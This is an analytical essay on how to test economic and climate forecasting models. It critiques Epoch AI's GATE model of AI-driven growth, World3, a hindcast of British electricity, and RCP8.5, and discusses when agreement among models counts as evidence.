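The *R&D wedge* accounts for companies capturing only part of the benefit of their research. The planner treats each dollar of research spending as 1/ξ of a dollar, with ξ set to 10 in the June tests.

With *investor uncertainty*, the planner is no longer certain that AI will eventually do every task. In the tests, the planner assigned a 50% chance to automation stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance to it reaching 100%.

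*Labour frictions* prevent displaced workers from moving to other tasks, as in the "no moves" columns above.

| Run | AI investment in 2025, share of world output | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24% | 23% in 2027 |
| R&D wedge | barely changed | not reported |
| Wedge and uncertainty | about 15% | not reported |
| All three add-ons | not reported | 12% a year at 40% automation |

With all three add-ons, growth still exceeds 30% a year around full automation. Even the 12% matches the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the 20th century. Potlogea and Ho had expected the add-ons to slow growth more. They also report that a much stricter ρ usually does not prevent a large acceleration.

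Growth stays fast under every change Potlogea and Ho tried, but in all of their tests AI can in fact automate every task, whatever the planner believes. The planner learns this as soon as automation passes 30%, so no uncertainty remains at 40%, where they measured growth. They also did not report a run that combines the strictest ρ with labour frictions, the combination that limits output most in the table above.

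A further test would cap automation at 40% of tasks, which Epoch AI's documentation says users can do. With the default ρ and mobile workers, output could then rise to at most 3.7 times its level without automation, after capital had adjusted. That rise would average 14% a year over ten years but only 4.4% over thirty, so the speed of AI's spread would matter as much as its extent.

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried other settings in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Fradkin changed the *FLOP gap*, the range of training compute over which automation rises from its starting level to 100%. When he reduced it from 55% to 40% of the distance between the largest initial training run and full automation, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. By the paper's formula, new automation then needs about 40 times as much training compute to start, but compute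 grows so fast in the model that the delay is only one year. Under the most pessimistic settings Benzell tried, growth still reached 10% a year by 2030. Benzell objected that a planning tool should at least allow a future without such a surge.

### Investment and growth up to late 2026

GATE's investment forecast has already proved wrong. The model's planner invests $25 trillion in 2025, which is 125 times GATE's starting figure for spending on AI computing in 2024 (about $200 billion, or 0.2% of world output).

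Later commitments still fall far short of the investment in GATE's runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), the Stargate consortium of OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX plans to spend $500 billion over four years, and the Terafab project of Elon Musk's companies starts with $55 billion. Together with similar programmes, these commitments total high hundreds of billions of dollars over five years. Even $1 trillion spent in a single year would be less than 1% of world output, compared with 15% in the more cautious GATE run.

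The growth forecast of 23% is for 2027, so there is no output data to test it against yet. It is nearly eight times the historical average of about 3% a year, and Benzell and Fradkin each put the chance of growth above 20% in that year at around one in a thousand. Official statistics may miss some of the gains from AI, which Epoch AI discussed in its newsletter in September 2026, but growth of 23% would go unnoticed only if they missed most of it.

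GATE overestimates investment in AI, but it may underestimate how fast the price of AI falls. Its starting rates of progress in hardware and software make effective compute two to three times cheaper each year. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the price of AI also falls when developers train smaller models to do the same work.

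### Is the planner's objective to blame?

GATE may overestimate investment because it assumes a planner who maximises everyone's welfare, while real investors seek profits. The add-ons test only parts of this explanation.

The R&D wedge is a weak test of whether investors capture the benefits. Because λ is 0.14, counting research spending at a tenth of its value reduces the progress the planner expects by only 28%. The wedge also does not apply to chip purchases, so the planner still counts the full value of everything the chips produce. A stronger test would reduce the planner's return on all AI investment.

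The sources also leave some doubt about how the wedge works. The paper's formula for the effect of an extra dollar of research seems to lack a division by ξ. Taken literally, the formula would raise that effect about sevenfold instead of lowering it. The paper also says the planner only underestimates the benefits of research, while Epoch AI's documentation says the add-on lowers the real benefits too.

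Certainty about the future explains more than the wedge does. The wedge alone changed little, so most of the fall from 24% to 15% must come from uncertainty or from its interaction with the wedge. But uncertainty changes the planner's information rather than its objective. Even 15% is about 80 times the share that companies invested in 2024.

None of these runs changed β or η, the two parameters of the objective. The Ramsey formula suggests that η matters more. If consumption grew by 23% a year, the planner's discount rate would be 5% + 1.45 × 23%, or 38%. Raising β to 7%, the highest value that GATE allows, would add only two percentage points. Raising η to 3 would bring the rate to 74%, because a planner with a high η places little value on extra consumption in a much richer future. But the paper cites reviews of the evidence that put η at about 1.2 or 1.7, so a value of 3 would be hard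 to defend.

Replacing the planner with competing companies would not necessarily reduce investment either. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch AI published, points out that with sufficiently complete markets the planner's solution is also the market's, except for the spillovers from research. Companies can even automate more than a planner would. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that each bear only a fraction of the demand lost when they replace workers. In its numerical example, competing companies automate at a rate of 0.44. The rate that maximises their joint profits is 0.26, and a planner who also cares about distribution chooses 0.04. (In climate models, too, separate decision makers do more of the harmful activity than a joint planner would.)

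*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents DICE-AI, which adds AI investment to the DICE model and computes the optimal path of that investment. When AI only automates tasks, as in GATE, the optimal investment rate generally rises over time because the benefits arrive gradually. Optimal investment therefore does not have to begin with a huge burst. The burst in GATE probably results largely from its assumptions about how quickly compute turns into automation.

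Epoch has offered several explanations for this gap. In its launch announcement, it blamed the assumption that AI can replace people in every task without extra equipment such as robots. Potlogea and Ho suggest that regulation, taxes and investors' caution may also contribute, and say that the main cause is hard to identify. They also take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. That inference is weak while the cause is unknown, because an error in the model would produce the same gap.

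Before GATE's release, Benzell proposed a more direct test, in which users set the saving rate instead of the model deriving it from the planner's welfare. Running GATE with AI investment fixed at its observed level would show whether the model's fast growth depends on its failed investment forecast.

Because of the adjustment costs, the link may be weaker than it looks. If the world's AI chips were worth $100 billion at GATE's initial prices, which is consistent with one estimate the paper cites, spending $25 trillion in a year would add only about 5.5 times as many chips as spending $200 billion. Cutting AI investment from 24% to 15% of world output would reduce the number of new chips by only about an eighth. This helps explain why growth held up so well when investment fell. The difference would compound over several years, though, so only a full run of the model can show how long the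 surge would be delayed.

### What the reviewers would change

Golub praised GATE but considered its fixed ρ a significant limitation, because AI's relationship with human workers is likely to change as AI improves. AI that does routine work can make experienced people more valuable at first, and later supervise or replace them. Golub warned that many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed between parts of the economy. Benzell and Fradkin also argued that a few tasks with no good substitutes can hold back the whole economy, even if most tasks are easy to substitute. Epoch's analysis does not test this because it varies a single ρ for all tasks.

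Golub also wanted the model to include market wedges, such as taxes and subsidies that make private returns differ from social ones. Companies may spend too little on research because others copy it, or too much because they are racing for a monopoly. Golub added that companies also ignore the risks that AI creates for others, so slower development might be better for society.

In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticises GATE as too conservative. Greenblatt argues that GATE's assumptions amount to ignoring superhuman performance, such as AI systems that do research faster or better than people. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation.

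The research formula supports this criticism. It makes progress depend on spending and does not include AI researchers as a separate input. Software efficiency initially grows 70% a year on $5 billion of research. For it to rise tenfold in the first year, spending would have to reach about $400 trillion, more than three times world output, even without the assumed limit on software efficiency. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself without much economic growth. Gains that fast would require the whole economy to grow more than 1,000% a year.

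The paper concedes most of the reviewers' points and leaves richer markets and a changing ρ to later versions. It also omits AI's effect on general productivity, partly because including it would often make growth accelerate without limit, which the solver cannot handle. Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both sides is a reason for moderate confidence, and that adding more bottlenecks risks forcing the model to produce a desired answer. The second point is fair, but leaving bottlenecks out is also a choice. Criticism from both sides also doesn't mean that the errors cancel out, because the need for robots, which the model omits, would slow growth in the next few years, while research done by AI might speed it up only later.

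### Davidson's model and its automation curve

GATE takes several ideas from Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which also turns compute into automated tasks but sets investment by a rule instead of finding an optimal plan. Investors "wake up" when AI can do 6% of cognitive work, and spending then grows faster. This rule avoids an implausible burst of investment in the first year, but only because the modeller chooses when the burst begins. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 20% of cognitive work by about 2036 and all of it by 2040.

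Users enter the training compute needed for full automation and the gap between that figure and the requirement for 20% automation. The code works out the rest of the curve from these two numbers. For 5% automation, for example, it uses

compute for 5% = compute for 100% / gap^(9.5/7)

If full automation needs 10^36 operations and 20% automation needs 10^32, the gap is 10^4 and the formula gives 10^30.6 for 5% automation. If a user then raises the compute requirement for the hardest tasks 1,000-fold but leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32, the gap becomes 10^7 and the requirement for 5% falls to 10^29.5. Assuming that the hardest tasks need more compute therefore cuts the requirement for the easiest ones by a factor of about 12, and investors recognize AI's potential about two and a half years earlier.

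Few people who change their minds about the hardest tasks would intend this. If the code instead sets the early milestones as fixed fractions of the 20% requirement, the wake-up date does not change, and the transition from 20% to full automation takes 11 years instead of 8.6. The formula for the curve is a structural assumption, so varying the two inputs cannot show its effect.

The inputs may also not be independent. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower transition means full automation arrives earlier. This is true in the model if only the gap changes. But evidence of serious bottlenecks could also be a reason to expect AI to substitute less well for human researchers, and to doubt that extra training can make AI much cheaper to run. When all three inputs change together, a slower transition can come with later full automation.

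In GATE, making full automation harder has the side effect of making the easiest new tasks harder too, the opposite of what happens in Davidson's model. This is because GATE's FLOP gap is a percentage of the distance between the largest initial training run and full automation. If a user makes full automation 1,000 times harder and leaves that percentage at 55%, the threshold for new automation rises from 10^30.6 to 10^31.9 operations. To keep the threshold in place, the user has to raise the gap to 65%. Since GATE's framework can accept any curve from compute to automation, an analyst could avoid both side effects by entering the compute needed for each milestone directly.

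## Testing model structures against the past

GATE's forecast of AI investment in 2025 was far too high, but modellers cannot tell from the error alone which assumption caused it. To find the cause of such an error, they can run a *hindcast*, a model run over a period that has already ended. They can give the model either what people knew or expected at the starting date or the inputs that later occurred, such as actual economic growth.

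Suppose that in 2000 a team projects a country's energy use for 2020. Energy use in 2000 is 100, and in the team's equation it grows by 0.8% for every 1% of economic growth. The team expects the economy to grow by 2% a year, but it grows by 3%, and energy use reaches 140. The team then lowers the 0.8 to 0.57 to fit the outcome.

| Run | Energy use in 2020 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Old equation, expected growth (the published projection) | 137 | −3 |
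| Old equation, actual growth | 161 | +21 |
| New equation, expected growth | 125 | −15 |
| New equation, actual growth | 140 | 0 |

The published projection looks excellent only because the team's underestimate of growth offset its overestimate of growth's effect on energy use. Rerunning the old equation with actual growth shows that the equation's own error is 21. With the better equation, the team would have made a worse forecast in 2000, because nothing would have offset its underestimate of growth. Testing an equation therefore requires running it with actual inputs, since comparing an old projection with events tests the inputs and the equation together.

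That run still doesn't show whether the equation has the wrong form or just the wrong number. The analyst can try every plausible value in place of 0.8, and if none fits, the form is wrong. The new equation's perfect fit is not evidence for it, because the team chose 0.57 to match the outcome. The new equation needs to be tested on another country or on later years.

### World2 and World3

The best-known dispute about a model's structure and its fit to the past began in the early 1970s. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a model called World2 for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, business people and officials worried about the planet's future. Hecox (1976) explains in *Limits to Growth Revisited* that the model tracks five quantities: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Natural resources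 can only shrink, but each of the others has an inflow and an outflow, such as births and deaths for population. The model has no planner or objective function. Forrester checked it by running it from 1900 to 1970 and comparing the results with historical patterns.

Dennis and Donella Meadows and their colleagues at MIT expanded it into World3, the model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972). In their "standard run", industry and population grow exponentially after 1970 until shrinking resources slow industry down. Food and medical services then decline, deaths rise, and growth ends well before 2100. When the team used what it considered the most optimistic estimates of technology, the collapse still came before 2100.

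Critics soon changed those technology assumptions. In a 1972 note in *Science*, Robert Boyd rewrote World2 from the viewpoint of a technological optimist, and the collapse disappeared. In 1973, a University of Sussex group that included Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman published a longer critique, which found that continuous technical progress throughout the model has the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes" (quoted in MacNeil, 2025, *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*).

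To see why this assumption matters so much, suppose output grows by 4% a year and depends on a resource that would last 250 years at today's rate of use.

| Technology | Yearly change in resource use | Resource lasts |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | +4% | about 61 years |
| One improvement that halves resource use per unit of output | +4% after the drop | about 78 years |
| Steady improvement, half as fast as output grows | about +2% | about 90 years |
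| Steady improvement, as fast as output grows | 0% | 250 years |
| Steady improvement, slightly faster than output grows | −1% | for ever |

A single improvement, however large, only delays depletion, because exponential growth eventually offsets it. Doubling the known reserves would have the same effect as the halving in the second row. Steady improvement can remove the limit, because if resource use falls by 1% a year, total future use never exceeds 100 years of use at today's rate.

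The MIT team disagreed, replying that it had not forgotten technology. World3 already included better health care, birth control, farming and resource discovery, while recycling and pollution control stayed off until the user switched them on as a single step. The team called technology "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", and said that adding "exponential technologies" to a model unsurprisingly produces endless growth. In 2004 it repeated that such rapid progress would not happen by itself or through the market alone.

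Forrester's check against 1900–1970 could not settle the argument, because a technology that starts in 1970 leaves the earlier years of the run unchanged. Later data on output may not settle it either, because output grows by 4% a year in every row of the table for the first 61 years. Resource use per unit of output differs between the rows from the start, so an analyst should compare the model with data on the disputed mechanism as well as on totals.

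Later comparisons have the same weakness. According to the website Resilience, Graham Turner in the 2010s and Gaya Herrington in the early 2020s both found a good fit between World3 and the data. However, all four scenarios Herrington tested fitted closely, including one in which technology removes most limits and one in which the world stabilises. For several variables, the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. In the standard run, industrial output falls from the mid-2020s and population from the mid-2030s, so the coming years will be a far harder test than the past fifty.

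Individual predictions from the debate have mixed records. MacNeil notes that *The Limits to Growth* projected a world population of 7 billion by 2002, about 12% above the actual figure, and that the world reached 7 billion about eight years later than projected. William Page of the Sussex group had expected the MIT figures to be too low. The Sussex group also thought it reasonable to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, which did not happen. These errors are evidence against both teams' inputs, but they don't show which team's structure was better.

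Hecox reports that critics who substituted "equally plausible" assumptions reached considerably different conclusions. Allen (1975) reviewed two such modifications in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, and concluded that Forrester and Meadows had overstated their model's value for policy. That seems right even though the critics' versions were no better supported than the original, because the critics only had to show that the collapse in the model depended on an assumption the data had not tested.

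### British electricity from 1990 to 2014

Most process-based IAMs assume that the energy system develops at the lowest cost. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, tested this assumption on the British electricity system, using a model called D-EXPANSE with perfect foresight and the inputs that actually occurred:

1. Collect historical electricity demand, fuel prices, building costs and plant closures. (Operating costs came from later modelling studies, because hardly any historical figures exist.)
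2. Find the cheapest way to meet demand over the whole period, in five-year steps.
3. Calculate the cost of what Britain actually built, using the same cost data.
4. Compare the two totals.

The gap is

(C_actual − C*) / C*

where C* is the lowest total cost. With the main set of inputs, it was 16% at a discount rate of 3.5% and 12% at 8%. Trutnevyte then varied costs, demand and technical data at random in 500 runs for each discount rate. The gap ranged from 13% to 23% at the lower rate and from 9% to 17% at the higher one, so errors in these inputs are unlikely to explain it.

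Some gap was inevitable, because no path that meets the model's constraints can cost less than the cheapest one. A gap of 9–23% means that the model predicted total spending fairly well, but it was less accurate about which technologies would be built. In the 1990s, British companies rushed to build gas-fired power stations, while the model built fewer of them and more coal and nuclear plants. The model also built no new capacity after 2008, because its inputs included the later fall in demand, whereas Britain kept adding capacity, mostly renewables.

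Politics explains part of the difference. The government had privatised the industry, and the regulator wanted newcomers to compete with the dominant coal generators. The regulator let regional electricity companies pass on to customers the cost of power from new gas plants, despite evidence that these plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced.

However, the hindcast tests cost minimisation and perfect foresight together, because D-EXPANSE assumes both. The model avoided gas partly because its inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000, which investors in 1992 did not know about. A planner who minimised cost using the price forecasts of the time might have built just as much gas as Britain did. Trutnevyte suggests tests with expected costs and with shorter foresight. If either change removed most of the difference between the model's results and what Britain built,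 modellers could keep cost minimisation and drop perfect foresight.

D-EXPANSE also left out climate policy. Trutnevyte argues that including it would have changed little, since the model built nothing after 2008. This is doubtful if the emissions limit had been strict enough to force the model to build or run cleaner plants, which would have raised its lowest cost and narrowed the gap.

To describe behaviour, cost minimisation needs at least a wide margin above the lowest cost. A search limited to systems within 5% of the lowest cost would have missed the path that Britain took. But when Trutnevyte widened the margin to the largest gap found, the possible capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. An earlier conference paper, Trutnevyte (2014), allowed a deviation of up to 17% for Britain in 2010–2050 and also found very different systems. A forecast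 with a margin wide enough to include the past therefore does little to narrow down the technology mix.

The near-best runs included Britain's actual costs, but this is weak support for the method because the slack was calculated from those same costs. A fair test would apply the slack from Britain to another country. British electricity was also unusual, as Trutnevyte acknowledges, because the market was being opened to competition. The gap might be smaller in a settled market, or larger during a rapid move to clean energy.

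### How modellers evaluate large models

Hindcasts of large IAMs are rare, and most cover only one sector. *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation* (Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues, 2017) lists examples for energy use in American buildings (1995–2010), the Indian economy's response to rising oil prices (2003–2006) and transport energy in Western Europe (1970–2003). The longest covers 33 years, less than half the time from now to 2100. Climate modellers, by contrast, routinely simulate the period from 1850 to 2005, and the IPCC devotes a chapter of each assessment to evaluating their models but has no such chapter for IAMs.

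In all three hindcasts, the modellers revised their assumptions to fit the data better. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but the same data can then no longer test it independently, as with the energy equation that the team adjusted to fit 2020. Keeping some years or countries out of the revision would leave data for a second check. Simpler models can also help. SIMPLE, a deliberately small model of world agriculture, reproduced global trends in cropland, production, yields and prices from 1961 to 2006. Researchers could then use it to examine assumptions that are hard to see in larger models.

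Wilson and colleagues distinguish a model's *behavioural validity*, whether its results match observations, from its *structural validity*, whether it represents the real mechanisms. They argue that a good match does not establish the right structure, because different equations or parameters can produce the same results and errors can cancel. People's preferences and policies also change, so a mechanism that worked in 1980 may not work in 2050. A poor match is not conclusive either, because the inputs may be wrong. Separating inputs from results is hard in an IAM, since economic growth can be either.

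They therefore recommend combining eight methods. Three use observations: hindcasts, comparisons of old projections with what actually happened, and checks against broad historical patterns. The other five are simpler models, comparisons between models, standard diagnostic runs, sensitivity analysis, and independent review of the documentation and code.

Checks against broad patterns avoid some of the problems of hindcasts, but they can miss large errors. Wilson and colleagues report that even in scenarios with strict climate policy, technologies change no faster than the fastest past rates. This eases the worry that models are too optimistic, but the check does not reveal models in which technologies change too slowly, like those that greatly underestimated the fall in solar costs.

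Wilson and colleagues also insist that IAMs are not meant to predict the future. This is a good defence of a run that calculates the cheapest way to meet a target, since the result can be right even if governments ignore it. The defence is weaker for a *baseline*, the run without new climate policy, because modellers measure the cost of a policy against it. If the baseline has too much coal, the estimated cost will also be wrong.

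### The record of emission scenarios

IAM teams have been publishing baselines for long enough to compare them with what happened. The IPCC's SRES set, from the late 1990s, included several baselines with no probabilities attached. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that emissions since 2000 had been near the top of the SRES range, and suggested that the scenarios might not cover enough of the uncertainty.

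The problem in the next generation of scenarios was at the top of the range. In 2011, a team led by Detlef van Vuuren proposed four *representative concentration pathways* (RCPs), named after the extra heating they reach in 2100: 2.6, 4.5, 6 and 8.5 watts per square metre. In DICE's equation, carbon dioxide alone would produce the highest figure only at about 4.5 times its 1765 level. Warming under RCP8.5 could reach 4.8 °C by 2100. A later version, SSP5-8.5, added a storyline of rapid growth based on fossil fuels.

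Ziehn (2026) describes the scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of an international project in which climate modellers run the same experiments. The set has high, medium and low pathways but no longer includes RCP8.5 or its successor. Cockerill (2026) reports in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* that the scientists behind the new set consider that level of emissions "implausible", and that the next IPCC assessment will not include it.

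RCP8.5 is an input to climate models, so the decision to drop it is not evidence about how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide causes. Donald Trump and other critics were therefore mistaken to take the decision as a sign that climate models had failed. Whether the IAMs that produced the scenario failed is a fairer question, but it is hard to answer because nobody gave RCP8.5 a probability.

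A forecast with a probability is easy to score. One common rule, the *Brier score*, is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.01, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. Over many forecasts, the average shows who is more reliable. RCP8.5 has no p to put into the formula. It was at about the 90th percentile of the baselines available when researchers chose it, but a rank among published scenarios is not a probability.

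The scenario also assumed no climate policy. Governments have since adopted climate policies, so emissions below the scenario's pathway do not refute it. Testing the model behind it would require rerunning the model with the actual policies, growth and technology costs. If the modelled emissions were still far too high, the error would lie in the model's structure.

Climate researchers give two explanations for the retirement of RCP8.5 that are hard to reconcile. Andrew King, a climatologist who worked on the new scenarios, says that climate action has averted the worst future once thought possible. Zeke Hausfather, Glen Peters and Piers Forster say that RCP8.5 was never likely, even if the world had ignored climate change. They can both be partly right, but the less likely the scenario was without climate policy, the less policy can have done to prevent it. Rerunning the original models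 with actual growth and technology costs, but no climate policy, would help to estimate how much policy contributed.

Researchers also disagree about whether they have misused RCP8.5. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters objected in *Nature* to studies that presented it as "business as usual", the expected result of no further climate action. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues countered that cumulative emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 pathway, and that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. This close match is weak evidence for later decades because the emissions pathways, like the World3 scenarios before 2020, had not had long to diverge.

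The objection is strongest for studies that used RCP8.5 alone to estimate the likely cost of climate change. Using it to test whether a dam or a coral reef would survive extreme warming was reasonable, since a stress test does not need a probable scenario. CMIP7 keeps a high pathway for this purpose. Its medium pathway is based on current policy, which makes it easier to compare with what actually happens. If the modelling teams also archive their code and their assumptions about growth, policies and costs, modellers in 2040 will be able to rerun the models with the actual inputs and find out whether the errors came from the model or its assumed inputs.

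## What agreement across structures shows about a forecast

Models with different structures can make the same error. In every scenario from the nine modelling teams in the AMPERE comparison, solar power got cheaper far more slowly than it did in reality. People are more inclined to believe a forecast when such models agree on it, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1960s about how much support that agreement provides.

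### Levins's argument

The biologist Richard Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, wanted to know whether a model's result came from its essential assumptions or from its simplifications. Levins's method was to study one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify it differently. If they lead to similar results, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Applied to a forecast, the argument runs as follows:

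1. Several models share a core assumption, and each adds its own false simplifications.
2. All of them produce the same result.
3. If one simplification produced the result, models without it would not show the result.
4. So the result probably comes from the core assumption.
5. The core assumption holds in the real world, and nothing else there cancels its effect.
6. So the result will probably happen.

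Levins's wording leaves some doubt about whether the argument stops at step 4 or continues to step 6, and much of the later dispute is about this.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, works through an example with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the number of prey V and the number of predators P change at the rates

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is how readily predators catch prey, and b is how many new predators each catch supports. The populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of r/a predators and m/(ab) prey. A pesticide that harms both species lowers r and raises m, so it leaves fewer predators and more prey on average. For example, if r is 1, m is 0.5, a is 0.1 and b is 0.5, the averages are 10 predators and 10 prey. If the pesticide changes r to 0.8 and m to 0.7, the averages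 become 8 predators and 14 prey.

Weisberg then adds a limit on how many prey the environment can feed. With a limit of 100, the pesticide changes the averages from 9 predators and 10 prey to about 7 and 14. The limit stops the endless cycles of the simple model, so the cycles were an artefact, but the effect of the pesticide remains. It also remains when the model limits how much each predator can eat.

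According to Weisberg, such a result follows if the shared structure is present, other things being equal. Price and Keppo's finding about electricity is also conditional. If somebody minimises cost under a tight cap on emissions, power stations cut their emissions before transport does. This can be true in every model without being a forecast, because governments may never impose the cap.

### Objections to the argument

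In 1993, Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if at least one of the models is true. If all of them are false, or nobody knows whether one is true, the agreement may only reflect something the models have in common. Every IAM is false in this sense because it simplifies.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, reply that a false model can have true parts. *Substantial* assumptions, in their terms, describe the mechanism of interest, *Galilean* assumptions deliberately leave out some real influence, and *tractability* assumptions only make the mathematics solvable. In DICE, the claim that warming reduces output is a substantial assumption, the absence of wars is a Galilean one, and the exponent of exactly 2 in the damage function is a tractability assumption.

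Their main example is Paul Krugman's 1991 model of why industry gathers in one region. Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Later modellers replaced this with a linear transport cost and also changed the equation for consumers' preferences, and industry still gathered in one place under similar conditions. The result therefore does not need the melting assumption, which is useful to know because that assumption is unrealistic.

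This only works if the alternative assumptions are false in different ways, and Levins describes a case where they were not. A standard equation for population growth is

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the population and K is the number the environment can support. According to Levins, the equation implies that a higher growth rate r leads to a smaller average population. Egbert Leigh found the same in a model with many species and no K. But Levins traced both results to one unintended feature: a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster. Adding a term −px for outside predators can reverse the result, because the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5. Two quite different models had agreed because they shared the same flaw.

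Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer beware*, consider it normal for models to share assumptions. They add that modellers never replace all the false ones, so those that remain could be producing the result, and conclude that robustness is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that every model contains idealisations, and that confidence can grow gradually as modellers replace more of them. But they agree that robustness analysis makes sense only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic. In many IAMs, those include a planner who minimises cost, and the British electricity hindcast gives reason to doubt that this describes actual behaviour.

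Odenbaugh (2013) poses a dilemma about the replacement assumption in *Robustness Redux*. Either it is true, and the modeller can use it without needing robustness, or it is also false, and one falsehood has replaced another. The dilemma is weaker when the two assumptions lie on opposite sides of the truth. No investor knows the whole future, and few ignore everything beyond next year, so a result that holds both with perfect foresight and with one-year windows probably holds for real investors, assuming it changes steadily between the two extremes. Levins reasoned similarly that the effects of natural selection of varying strength should fall between those of selection at its weakest and at its strongest.

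Levins's argument draws much of its appeal from a comparison with measurement, which Harris (2021) rejects in *The epistemic value of independent lies*. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, the person's weight explains the agreement, because it causes every reading. Emissions in 2100, however, do not cause a model's output today. The world influences models through the data modellers use, but models built on the same data are more like scales from one factory, which could all share a fault.

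Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* defends robustness analysis but grants that agreement alone adds no empirical evidence for a result. Showing that the result survives without a simplification only strengthens the link between the core assumption and the result. Empirical evidence can come indirectly, if the same core assumption also produces another result that modellers have checked against data. The core assumption must be the same because a model can fit past data without that fit supporting its forecast. World3's fit to the years before 1970, for example, was no evidence for a later collapse, because the model would have fit those years equally well if it had included the technological progress that removes the collapse.

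Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, looked for conditions under which agreement among climate models would make a prediction likely to be true. Parker calls the findings "disappointing", because the arguments examined do not justify that inference for present-day models, even though their basis in well-tested physics should make them a favourable case. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, argues that agreement is a reliable sign only when the competing hypotheses exclude one another, and does not attribute the problem to the models. For example, emissions cannot peak both before and after 2040, but cheap solar power and public opinion can both lower emissions, so support for one of those hypotheses need not count against the other.

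Agreement among IAMs is weaker evidence than agreement among climate models, because IAMs also model the economy and have passed fewer tests against historical data. Steps 1 to 4 of the argument are sound if the models' simplifications really differ, but step 5 needs evidence from outside the models.

### How much shared errors cost

Suppose N models have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation c. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part common to all the models, with variance cσ², and a separate part with variance (1 − c)σ². Averaging the models reduces only the separate parts, so the error variance of the average is

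σ²(c + (1 − c)/N)

The average of n independent models has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent models that N correlated ones are worth:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

| Correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

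If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten models provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models provides more than two independent ones would. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) analyses this problem for information sources in general.

Forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States give a rough check on the formula. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2025) reports an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models that forecast cases. It also reports how 28 models performed against a naive forecast that repeats the latest observation. The median model's error was 87% of the naive forecast's. If 28 models had independent errors of that size, the error of their average would be about 16% of the naive forecast's. With a correlation of 0.60, the formula predicts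 68%. The actual figure was 66% for the combined forecast and 67% for the best single model. The close match is partly luck, since the error figures appear to come from forecasts of deaths instead of cases, and the models were not equally good.

Shared errors also make a group of models look too certain. The shared part of the error moves every model in the same direction, so the variance between models averages only (1 − c)σ². At a correlation of 0.5, the real error variance is twice the variance between models. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) derives the same correction for climate models.

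Disease forecasters can estimate c because they soon learn what happened. Nobody can do this for forecasts of 2100, so a narrow spread between models could mean that they are all accurate or that they share one large error. The best an analyst can do is look for parts that the models share. For example, RICE and DSICE descend from DICE, and many models use the same population projections. Ten models connected in these ways should not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Adding one model with an unusual structure, such as one in which public opinion sets climate policy, may be more useful than adding ten more models of a cost-minimising planner, even if the unusual model is less accurate.

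### Three claims behind the word "robust"

People use "robust" for three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The result does not depend on the assumptions tested | Runs that change those assumptions, separately and together |
| The result is true | Evidence that the assumptions common to all runs hold in the real world |
| A policy does well whatever is true | The policy's results in many futures, including some chosen to make it fail |

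The 2030 emissions cuts in DICE are all 24% because the model limits how fast emissions can fall, so their agreement is no reason to expect the world to cut emissions by that much.

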